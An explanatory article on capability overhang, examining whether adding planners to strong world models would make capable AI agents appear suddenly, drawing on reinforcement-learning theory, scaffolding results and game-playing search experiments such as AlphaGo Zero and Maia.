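# Capability overhang: whether strong world models would make capable AI agents arrive in a jump

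## World models, planners and the meaning of overhang

Capability overhang is ability that existing AI systems could already deliver but that nobody has yet drawn out of them. One version of the idea concerns world models, which predict what happens next in an environment, including what would follow from a given action. Developers could improve a world model for years while it does nothing except answer questions. If someone then added a planner, which uses the model's predictions to compare possible courses of action and picks the one that best serves a goal, the combined system might suddenly do things that no earlier AI system could. The size and speed of that change would depend mostly on how much a planner can accomplish with a world model.

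### Models, planners, policies and agents

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. The AI version of his idea has no settled definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea's history and reports that researchers in robotics, video generation and other fields use "world model" for very different systems.

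An older, plainer definition of a model is mostly enough for the question of overhang. In the textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Given a situation and an action, the model returns the next situation and a reward, a number that scores the result. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability. Others draw a single outcome at random according to those probabilities, like rolling a dozen dice instead of working out the chance of each total.

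The survey *World Models* (2026) lists action-conditioning and multi-step rollout among the properties that separate a world model from an ordinary predictive model. Action-conditioning means that the prediction changes with the action being considered. Multi-step rollout means that the model can predict many steps ahead by taking its own output as its next input. Realistic output guarantees neither property. The Shanghai team points out that a video generator may produce striking footage of the future and still be a poor basis for control, because it fails to track hidden facts or what an intervention would change.

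A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Sutton and Barto use "planning" for any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Planning in this sense need not look like deliberation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers, contrasts a chess program that searches through a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, because training has built a kind of implicit planning into it. So a planner can be code added around an unchanged model, or it can develop inside the model as training changes it.

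An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A predictor is a world model that people use only to answer questions or give probabilities, and it has no goal of its own. Some classifications count planners as a kind of world model, but the argument about overhang needs the two kept apart because it is about world models getting far ahead of planners. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the agent, which selects the action.

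Sutton and Barto show what planning adds using agents that had to find the way through a maze of 47 positions, with four possible moves and a reward only at the exit. Each agent learned from its own steps and recorded them in a model. The agents differed only in how many simulated steps they replayed from that model after each real one. An agent with no replay needed about 25 runs to reach near-best performance, while one with five simulated steps needed about five runs and one with fifty needed three. Halfway through the second run, the agent without planning had learned only the move next to the exit, while the fifty-step agent already had a route covering much of the maze. The test was favourable to planning because the model never contained a mistake. Planning made learning faster, but every agent ended up with roughly the same short route.

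### Nine plans for a stalled pump

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. One method is to ask the predictor repeatedly what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer, and feed the resulting observations back in. *Superintelligent Agents* describes this as a way a user could misuse a harmless predictor or accidentally turn it into an agent. Another method is to ask the predictor about the consequences of each candidate action and have the code compare them. *AI Safety* (2026) sketches a system of this general kind, in which an outer program receives a goal, works out a plan and proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch, while the predictor forecasts what the action would do. Engineers call such an outer program a scaffold or harness. It calls an unchanged model repeatedly, keeps a memory, and lets the model use tools.

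In an invented example, a pump has stalled and a technician has time for two steps, each of which can be a restart, a wait or one piece of manual work. A predictor gives the chance that the pump will run again after each of the nine possible plans, and for now all nine figures are assumed to be correct.

| First step | Then restart | Then clear the filter | Then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
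| Drain | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The nine figures average 0.20, and the best is 0.70. A loop that turns this table into behaviour has five steps:

1. List the possible plans.
2. Ask the predictor for the chance of success of each.
3. Pick the plan with the highest figure.
4. Carry out its first step.
5. Observe the result, and start again with the steps that remain.

Now suppose that last year's predictor gave every plan a 0.20 chance of success, which was right on average but useless for choosing between plans. The new predictor is far better, but a technician who picks plans without consulting it still succeeds one time in five. When the loop chooses the plan, the success rate is 0.20 with the old predictor and 0.70 with the new one. The year of progress in prediction therefore made no difference to any pump until something used the predictions to choose plans.

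A simpler agent might judge each first step by the average of its row and only then consider the second. It would choose restarting (average 0.28) over draining (0.25), and could then reach at most 0.35. Draining looks poor unless the agent is already considering the filter. The agents differ in their horizon, which is how far ahead they plan, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need for the task.

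The loop in this example can fail because of a single wrong prediction. Suppose the predictor assigns 0.80 to draining and then restarting, which never works. Its other eight figures are exactly right, but the loop picks this plan and fails every time, so the technician would do better choosing at random. The number of plans also grows quickly, from nine for two steps with three options each to 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty, so any planner with a long horizon has to ignore almost all of them.

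### What "non-agentic" means

LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded, wants to build powerful predictors that are not agents, which it calls Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), its overview, divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only show a weight, whereas a language model (a program that predicts text) with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

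A non-agentic system can therefore be intelligent. LawZero's design aims for high intelligence with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. In the pump example, the predictor has all the knowledge but no preference about whether the pump runs. The preference comes from the line of the loop that picks the highest figure. If that line picked the lowest figure instead, the same predictor and table would guide a saboteur to drain the pump and restart it dry.

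So "non-agentic" describes a component, and a system built around a non-agentic component may still be agentic. LawZero's researchers accept this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their training method is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but they state that these guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a model which only predicts human text can easily acquire goal-directedness through scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that earns a reward.

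### Overhang, planning gain and jump

The word "overhang" comes from an older worry about computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does, so that many more such systems would soon follow the first. Writers have since used the word in several other senses, and the forum post *taboo compute overhang* advises people to define "compute overhang" whenever they use it, or drop it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. It reports that ChatGPT users at the 95th percentile of usage draw on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user on the same subscription. This is a gap in adoption, and persuading people to use the product more would close it.

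With world models, overhang is the difference between what the agents now in use achieve and what the best attainable planner could achieve with existing models, even if no one has built that planner yet. If technicians everywhere use a simple agent that scores 0.35, and a better planner with the same world model would score 0.70, the overhang is 0.35.

Planning gain is narrower than overhang. It is the rise in task performance from adding a particular planner to an unchanged model. Researchers can measure it by running the task with and without the planner. They can't measure overhang as directly because nobody knows what the best attainable planner is. Instead, they study it through elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffolds or further training to find the most a model can do. Each success raises the lower bound on what the model could do, but a failure is only weak evidence of a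 limit because the next scaffold might succeed.

A jump is a gain that arrives much faster than the earlier trend, and it can be measured in years of progress at the old rate. If success with pumps had been rising by 0.05 a year and a new loop then raised it from 0.35 to 0.70 within a month, that would be seven years of progress in one month. The same gain spread over seven years would not be a jump.

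The size of a planning gain depends on what one measures. If a contractor's chance of repairing one pump doubles from 35% to 70%, the chance of repairing ten in a row rises from about one in 36,000 to about one in 35, assuming each attempt is independent. The same compounding applies to an agent that must get every step of a long job right, so a moderate planning gain can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

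How much a jump surprises people also differs from how steep it is. If a laboratory publishes its plan for a new planner a year ahead, the planner may cause a steep jump that surprises hardly anyone. A slow improvement can still surprise people who were watching the wrong measure. The distinction matters to governments because the speed of a change limits how long they have to react once it begins, while advance warning determines how much they can prepare.

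### The claim in four premises

The claim that strong world models would make capable agents arrive in a jump needs four things to be true:

1. Predictors get well ahead of the agents that people build on them.
2. Adding a planner is cheap.
3. The planner extracts much of the gap.
4. This happens quickly, or without people expecting it.

Any of these can fail, and a partial failure makes the jump smaller without abolishing it.

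Predictors can get ahead of agents because they can learn from enormous quantities of existing text and video without acting. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events in physical systems, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training dataset. Chu and colleagues add that agents gather exactly the experience that improves a model in the situations where decisions depend on it. If the best models need that experience, models and agents will improve together and the gap between them will stay narrow.

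How much work a planner must do depends on what the predictor predicts. In the pump example the loop was trivial because the predictor had already done the hard part by supplying each whole plan's chance of success. Go is the opposite case. As *Superintelligent Agents* points out, the rules fit on a page of code and are a perfect world model of the game, yet perfect play is beyond any computer and strong play takes large neural networks. Go players had this model long before any machine could beat them. If a predictor can instead predict who will probably win from a given position, the planner only needs to compare those predictions. The case that planning will be easy is strongest for predictors that can judge distant outcomes, which are also the hardest to build.

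Closing the gap means trusting the model where it is most optimistic, which is why the loop with one bad figure ended up failing every time. The same LawZero-linked paper warns of "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Sutton and Barto found that the direction of the error matters. When they blocked the short path through a maze, agents that still believed in it wandered without reward for a while, then found the new route. When they instead opened a shortcut, two of their three agents never found it, and more planning made finding it less likely because their models still showed no shortcut. The agent that found it received a bonus for retrying moves it had not tried for a long time. An overly optimistic model is corrected when its plans fail, which is tolerable in a maze but may not be with a real pump. An overly pessimistic model can stay wrong indefinitely, leaving part of the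 gap open.

Capable agents would arrive gradually if developers attached the best planner they could to every new model as it appeared, because the overhang would never build up. A large overhang can accumulate only if something holds planners back. The method may be unknown or too expensive to run, or developers may deliberately avoid building agents because they consider them dangerous. The forum writers who coined the phrases "agency overhang" and "planning overhang" worry about deliberate abstention, because predictors would keep improving while it lasted, and the first person to break it would need only to write the planning loop.

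## What mathematical theory says a planner can get from a model

If every one-step prediction a world model makes is accurate enough, the plan that looks best in the model is nearly the best plan in reality. The longer the plan, the more accurate those predictions must be.

Most of this work describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Earlier states and actions affect what happens next only through the current state.

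### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved what researchers now call the simulation lemma. It compares how one policy does in the real environment with how it does in a model. They showed that the accuracy a model needs rises only polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of the plan. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version that is easier to read. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, then for every policy

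|V − V′| ≤ r × H + q × H(H − 1)/2

where:

- V is the total reward that the policy earns on average in the real environment.
- V′ is the total that the model predicts for the same policy.
- H is the horizon, in steps.
- r is the model's largest error about the average reward for a single step.
- q is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states in a single step. If a pump really restarts with probability 0.70 and the model gives 0.69, q is 0.01.

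The second term grows with roughly the square of the horizon, because a longer plan has more steps where the model can be wrong and more reward left for each error to affect. A wrong prediction with 60 steps left can throw the total off by up to 60 steps of reward. If the model's rewards are exact and q is 0.01, the predicted total can be off by at most 0.45 out of 10 over 10 steps and 49.5 out of 100 over 100 steps. At about 200 steps the possible error is as large as the whole reward, so the formula guarantees nothing.

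Lobel and Parr showed that this formula overstates how wrong a model can be about long plans, because it counts some misplaced probability more than once. Their corrected limit for the 100-step case is about 37 out of 100, and they built an example that reaches such a limit exactly. In the example, the real environment gives the full reward at every step, but the model wrongly includes a small chance of entering a state with no reward. The example offers no choice between plans, so this error can't lead a planner to a worse one. A model can therefore be as wrong as the lemma allows about a plan's reward and still rank the plans correctly.

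When a planner chooses between plans, the one that scores best in the model can fall short of the truly best plan by up to twice the limit. In the worst case, the model scores the best plan too low by the full limit and another plan too high by the full limit, and the planner picks the other plan. In the running example, the loss is at most 0.9 out of 10 over ten steps and at most 73 out of 100 over a hundred. To keep the possible loss at the same share of the available reward, a planner that looks ten times further ahead needs a model about ten times as accurate.

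### Small errors over long jobs

The same compounding applies to any job in which every step has to succeed, such as the contractor's ten pumps in a row. If the steps are equally reliable and fail independently, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
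| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If the reliability of each step rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the success rate on a 10-step job rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, but on a 100-step job it rises from 0.37 to 0.90. On a 1,000-step job it rises from almost zero to 0.37, so anyone who tests agents only on jobs that long would see success appear suddenly.

This threshold is less abrupt than it looks. Suppose the error rate halves every year, starting from 4% a step. Success on 100-step jobs would then go from 2% to 13%, 37% and 61% over three years. That is fast, but slow enough to notice. A planner that cut the error rate tenfold at once would equal a little over three years of progress at that pace. This holds for jobs of any length, though the length affects how visible the jump is.

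The arithmetic doesn't hold when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no errors on the others. Its average reliability per step is still 0.99, yet it completes 99% of jobs of any length, and no threshold appears. An error can also make later errors more likely, because even a small one can put the agent in situations that its model covers less well. Long jobs then fail more often than the table predicts.

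Checking has the opposite effect. If an agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.99. A few lines of code produce that gain without changing the model. But the check has to be reliable, and the second attempt has to be independent of the first, which is unlikely if the agent has misread the job, because it will probably misread it again.

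The number of steps a task takes is not fixed either. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation when agents could combine several steps into one higher-level action or split a goal into subgoals. Agents trained on short tasks often managed longer ones without further training.

### Learning a model before anyone chooses a goal

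The claim about overhang assumes that a model built without any goal in view will serve goals that people think of later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can work. Their method has four steps:

1. For each state, invent a reward for reaching it, and train policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. Run a random mixture of those policies and record what happens.
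3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When someone supplies a real goal, run an ordinary planner on the estimated model.

Step 4 needs no new data. The guarantee of near-optimal plans covers any number of goals, including goals an adversary picks after exploration ends.

The records must cover every action in every "significant" state, meaning every state that some policy could reach with more than a tiny probability. States that no policy can reach don't matter, because no plan would go through them. Compared with preparing for one known goal, preparing for every goal multiplies the number of trials by the number of states. An environment with 1,000 states therefore takes about a thousand times as many trials, and Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do much better.

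This is the closest thing in theory to a capability overhang, because the model supports near-optimal behaviour for every possible goal but produces none of it until someone adds a planner.

A developer may still need to build agents to get there. The explorer in step 1 is itself an agent that pursues one invented reward after another, and random wandering is a poor substitute. If reaching some state takes 20 correct choices in a row between two options, a random wanderer gets there about once in a million attempts. The proof also assumes a finite number of states that the explorer can observe fully. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the same two-phase scheme to larger environments that have a simple linear structure.

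In an older algorithm by Kearns and Singh, the agent improves together with its model, so no gap opens between them. The model is partial, containing only the states the agent has visited often enough to know well. Kearns and Singh proved that such a model always yields either a near-optimal plan or a plan with a good chance of soon reaching an unfamiliar state. The agent therefore plans from early on and may never need a complete model.

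### What passive records leave out

Large predictors are trained mostly on recorded observations and text, not on data from exploration designed for coverage. In a hypothetical log of 200 stalled pumps, technicians drained the 100 badly clogged pumps, and 50 recovered. They left the 100 mildly clogged pumps alone, and 80 recovered. If the log omits how clogged each pump was, a good predictor trained on it will give drained pumps a 50% chance of recovery and untouched pumps 80%.

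Those forecasts are correct for pumps that technicians treat as they did in the log. But a planner needs to know what would happen if it intervened. A planner that took the forecasts as the effects of draining and waiting would always wait, even if only 10% of badly clogged pumps recover when left alone. Even if the log recorded how clogged each pump was, it would contain no evidence about leaving a badly clogged pump alone, because no technician ever did so.

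*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's predicted return using the model's error on its training data and the distance between that policy and the one that produced the data. Both terms again grow roughly with the square of the horizon. The guarantees for a predictor trained on records of human behaviour are therefore strongest for plans that resemble what people already do and weakest for the novel plans that would make a jump impressive. Written text is a partial exception, since people also write down the results of experiments.

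An imperfect model can still reduce the real-world experience an agent needs. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, for one class of environments, a policy copied directly from a simulator may fail in reality, but an agent can still learn from the same simulator how to explore efficiently. The agent then needs exponentially less real-world experience than it would with direct copying or without a simulator. It still needs some, and gathering it takes time in physical tasks.

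### Why a planner gets less than the model contains

Planning can take a lot of computation even with a perfect model, as Go shows. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) studies planners that can only query a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state. The paper's planner tries each action several times and repeats this from every resulting state, down to a chosen depth. It then works backwards to estimate which first action is best. The computation required does not depend on how many states the environment has, but it grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and three samples of each, the tree has about 60 million branches at ten steps and 3.7 quadrillion at twenty.

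They also proved that no planner with only a simulator can, in general, avoid computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. One hard case is a tree of two-way choices, H steps deep, in which a single randomly placed leaf holds all the reward. Nothing along the way indicates where that leaf is, so the planner has to try on the order of 2^H paths, and each doubling of computing power lets it search only about one step deeper.

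Real problems are often easier. Kearns and colleagues note that a planner can prune bad branches, merge branches that lead to the same state, and sample less at greater depth. It can also stop searching early and estimate each position's long-term value, in Go, for example, by predicting the winner.

Search also makes a planner more likely to choose a plan that its model overrates, as happened with the pump loop, where one wrong figure led to failure. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans. Suppose a thousand plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best-looking plan will appear to have about an 82% chance of success, compared with 65% if the planner had looked at only ten plans. The chosen plan will succeed half the time in either case, so the extra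 search makes the forecast less accurate without improving the result.

The simulation lemma holds for every policy, including one that steers towards the model's mistakes, so exploiting those mistakes can't do much harm if the errors are small everywhere. The danger comes from models that have a small average error but large errors in places the training data rarely covered. Prediction benchmarks can miss these large errors because they mostly measure the average.

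Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a planner uses a model estimated from data, a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. They liken this to overfitting, because a longer horizon gives the planner a richer set of policies to choose from, and with limited data some of them will look good by accident. With a mediocre model, a deep planner may therefore do worse than a shallow one, and the useful depth grows as the model improves.

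The last obstacle is objective mismatch, the difference between what makes a prediction accurate and what makes it useful for choosing actions. Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning show where the difference comes from by giving the simulation lemma as an exact equation, in which each error in a next-state probability is weighted by the long-run value of that state. Confusing two states of equal value therefore does no harm, but confusing a healthy pump with one that is about to seize may ruin the whole job, even if the two look almost identical on video.

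*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to minimise, because the known limits on prediction error are already tight. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and for decisions. So some of a predictor's lead over existing agents may be accuracy that no planner can use. Training the predictor on what matters for decisions would help, but someone would have to specify which decisions, and that would make the predictor less free of goals.

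### Every general agent contains a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worked in the other direction and asked what a capable agent must already know. Their agents receive goals made of several sub-goals to reach in order. Two numbers describe an agent's competence:

- n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that it can handle.
- δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6.

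They proved that the choices of any such agent reveal the environment's transition probabilities. The method is to offer either-or goals. Picture telling a maintenance agent that it may aim either for a restart to work at most six times in ten attempts, or for it to work more than six times. A competent agent goes for the likelier of the two, and by moving the dividing line the questioner can work out how often restarts succeed. If P is the true probability of some transition and P′ the estimate recovered in this way, then

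|P′ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the probability can be recovered from an optimal agent's choices to within 0.10 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and to within 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. Even at δ = 0.9, which allows very poor performance, 5,001 sub-goals bring the error down to 0.03. An agent that is competent over long horizons must therefore have an accurate model, whether or not its developers set out to build one. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. In a small 20-state test environment, the recovered model's average error shrank as the number of sub-goals grew, at the rate the theorem gives, even though the trained agents failed completely on some goals.

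The theorem covers environments that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observable environments. The original theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

An overhang would require the converse, that anyone with an accurate model can get a capable agent out of it. Richens and colleagues remark that an accurate model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective without new data. The simulation lemma supports this, but only under conditions that their theorem does not guarantee. The model must be accurate in the states the plan leads to, there must be enough computing power for the search, and the goal must be expressed in terms of the model's states. A video predictor may forecast the next minute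 of a shop in detail and still give a planner nothing that corresponds to "the customer is satisfied".

The theorem shows that no agent can be reliable across many long tasks without a correspondingly good model, so if there is a gap between the two, the model must be ahead. But the proof also gives developers a reason not to build the model first, because training an agent on varied long goals produces a world model along the way.

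### What a loop adds to an unchanged model

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, October 2026) proves that a simple loop around a model can help even when the model already contains the relevant knowledge, and explains why.

The task is to decide whether any route leads from one point to another through a network of one-way links. The model does only a trivial lookup of whether a direct link leads from one given point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of points reached so far and queries the model about the links out of each one until it finds the destination or has no points left to check. For a network of N points, this takes at most N² queries and always gives the right answer.

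They then asked whether a single model, given the whole network, could answer without the loop. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers however large its input. Gai and colleagues proved that no transformer with fixed depth and reasonable size can get every network right, even if it first writes out a short chain of reasoning, meaning one whose length only doubles when the input size is squared. The proof relies on standard assumptions about numerical precision and on a conjecture, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every problem that a machine with very little memory can solve if it always guesses correctly.

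The network's links were already in the input, so the scaffold adds computation here rather than knowledge. It runs the steps in the right order and stores the intermediate results.

Gai and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to do without its scaffold by training "student" models on records of a scaffolded "teacher". On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, students of the same size as the teacher's model performed worse than the teacher across the amounts of data, training lengths and record formats the researchers tried. Larger students caught up with the teacher and eventually overtook it. A student of the original size could match a teacher with a simpler scaffold, at least on problems like those it had trained on. That scaffold deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error and tried again.

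The scaffold also helped with longer reasoning. In a test with arithmetic expressions of 20 operations, it sampled 16 candidates for each step and a perfect checker discarded the invalid ones. Accuracy stayed high even when the model had trained on only the first few steps. Without the scaffold, the model did badly until it had learned to write out 19 of the 20 steps, when it matched the accuracy it had with the scaffold.

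The pattern held for a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. On its own, the model solved about 31% of the problems. A scaffold that combined 85 calls to the model in a tree solved 43.6%, while a same-size student trained on the scaffold's output levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. On QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specially trained to write olympiad proofs, trees of up to seven calls gave no clear gain.

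These results support the view that a scaffold can get more out of a fixed model than the model can produce in one pass, though the next model may well do as much without the scaffold. The impossibility proof also does not cover models that reason at length, as many current ones do. Developers who train a model to reason for longer are already building part of the planner into it, which leaves less for an outside loop to add.

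### Which of the four premises theory supports

Theory most strongly supports the premise that a planner can close much of the gap. This holds if the model's error per step is small compared with one divided by the number of steps in the plan, even in unusual states the planner may explore, and if the planner can recognise the goal in the model's predictions.

Adding a planner to a model takes little code, and little new data if the model's training data had good coverage. It takes little computing power when plans are short or the model's estimates of distant outcomes are accurate. Otherwise, the computation needed for search can grow exponentially with plan length, and faster hardware would bring the gain gradually, by lengthening plans a few steps at a time.

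Theory allows predictors to get well ahead of agents but gives no reason to expect it. The strongest proof that learning without a goal can prepare a planner for any later goal relies on an explorer that deliberately visits every reachable state. A predictor trained on existing records has no comparable guarantee, and its training gives less assurance that its predictions are right as plans depart further from those records.

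These proofs don't predict how quickly agents will improve. If the reliability of each step improves steadily, the length of job that agents can finish also grows steadily, even though the success rate on any one long job may climb steeply. A jump requires a sudden rise in the reliability of each step, which could happen if someone added a good checker or a deep search to a strong model that had neither. Whether strong models ever go without these additions for long depends on developers.

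## Experiments in board games and poker: adding search to a trained network

Board games come closer than almost any other task to the conditions in which a planner should, in theory, do well. The rules are an exact world model, a win is easy to recognise, and researchers can count how often a network with a planner beats the same network without one. The network is trained to estimate which moves are worth considering and who will probably win from a given position.

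### How tree search uses a network

Most of the programs in these experiments plan with Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for every move and a value, which estimates the chance that the player to move will win. The search uses both to grow a tree of imagined positions, one simulation at a time:

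1. Begin at the real position and follow moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest Q + U.
2. On reaching a position that the network has not yet evaluated, run the network on it once and store the result.
3. Go back up the path, add one visit to each move on it, and update Q, the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through that move.
4. When the budget of simulations runs out, play the move with the most visits.

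U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried:

U = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, T is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant.

In an invented position after 100 simulations with c = 1, move A has a probability of 0.70, 69 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its Q + U is 0.60. Move B has a probability of 0.10, four visits and an average value of 0.45, so its Q + U is 0.65. The next simulation explores B, although A has the higher average value. If B's average stays at 0.45, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A after two more visits to B. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, B's average rises and the search keeps exploring B.

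The network's move probabilities steer the search away from hopeless moves, and its value estimates let the search judge positions without playing every line to the end, which keeps the tree small enough to search.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver's team entered the trained network in a tournament in two forms. The full program searched for five seconds before each move. The raw network played the move it gave the highest probability, without searching. The raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program reached 5,185.

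Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the formula. If the weaker player is d points behind, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player 200 points behind should score about 0.24. For the gap of 2,130 points, the formula gives the raw network about one win in 211,000 games.

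Nobody played close to 211,000 games between the two, so that figure is an extrapolation. The formula assumes that A's results against B and B's results against C determine A's results against C, and small departures from that assumption add up over a long chain of opponents. Over short distances the ratings predicted results well. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, which predicts a score of 87 out of 100. It won 89 games of a 100-game match, though the match allowed more thinking time than the tournament. For the larger gap, one can safely conclude only that the raw network would almost never win.

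AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in October 2015, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament, slightly above the raw network. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017, had a rating of 4,858. Search therefore raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than the 1,714 points DeepMind's programs gained in the 15 months between those two victories.

The gain took a lot of extra computation. The raw network evaluates one position per move. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds probably allowed thousands of simulations.

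### A network that learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero is an imperfect test of overhang because its network learned from the search. During training, the program played 29 million games against itself, searching before every move. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the actual game results. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger.

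The raw network had therefore already learned a good deal of planning, and a network trained only to predict would probably have been weaker. More importantly for the overhang claim, this network could not have existed before its planner, so there was never a strong predictor without search.

The same team also trained a network of identical design on human games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set, more than any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero's network was worse at predicting human professionals' moves, but when both used search, it overtook the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. Accuracy in predicting human moves was a poor guide to how useful a network would be for planning.

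### Search on networks that only predicted people

The cleaner test starts with a network trained to imitate people and adds search afterwards. Jacob, Wu and colleagues did this in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). For chess they used the existing Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The networks also estimate how a game will end, and the search uses these estimates to evaluate positions.

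The researchers left the networks unchanged and added a small tree search of 50 simulations per move. They then had the searching version play 1,000 games against the raw version at each of several settings of c, which controls how closely the search follows the network's own probabilities. At some settings the searching version won more than 90% of the games, a gap of about 380 Elo points.

Some of that margin may have little to do with foresight. Both versions picked moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. A network that gives blunders a total probability of 1% on each move will blunder at least once in about a third of its 40-move games. Search concentrates its visits on a few good moves, so it would prevent many of these blunders even if it looked only a short way ahead.

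Even so, this is the best evidence from games that a pure predictor can have unused playing strength. Jacob and colleagues note that Go networks trained on top players' games had reached only a middling expert level without search. They estimate that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of points below those players. They expected search to close that gap in chess but did not test this against people.

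Search also made the networks better predictors. In chess, the strongest Maia network's accuracy at guessing human moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the improvement was larger when predicting stronger players, who presumably plan more. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. This bears on the premise that predictors will get far ahead of planners, because a developer who only wants better forecasts of what skilled people do may still have a reason to build planning into the predictor.

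### Poker and other games with hidden or simultaneous moves

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and the value of a bet depends on what opponents would infer from it, so ordinary tree search is unsound in such games. The leading alternative is regret minimisation, which repeatedly simulates the players' choices and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

The best-known examples are Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019), poker programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm. Each computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then searched during play for a better one for the current situation. Both beat leading professionals, which shows that search during play can work when cards are hidden. But these matches don't measure how much the search helped, because they included no games with it turned off.

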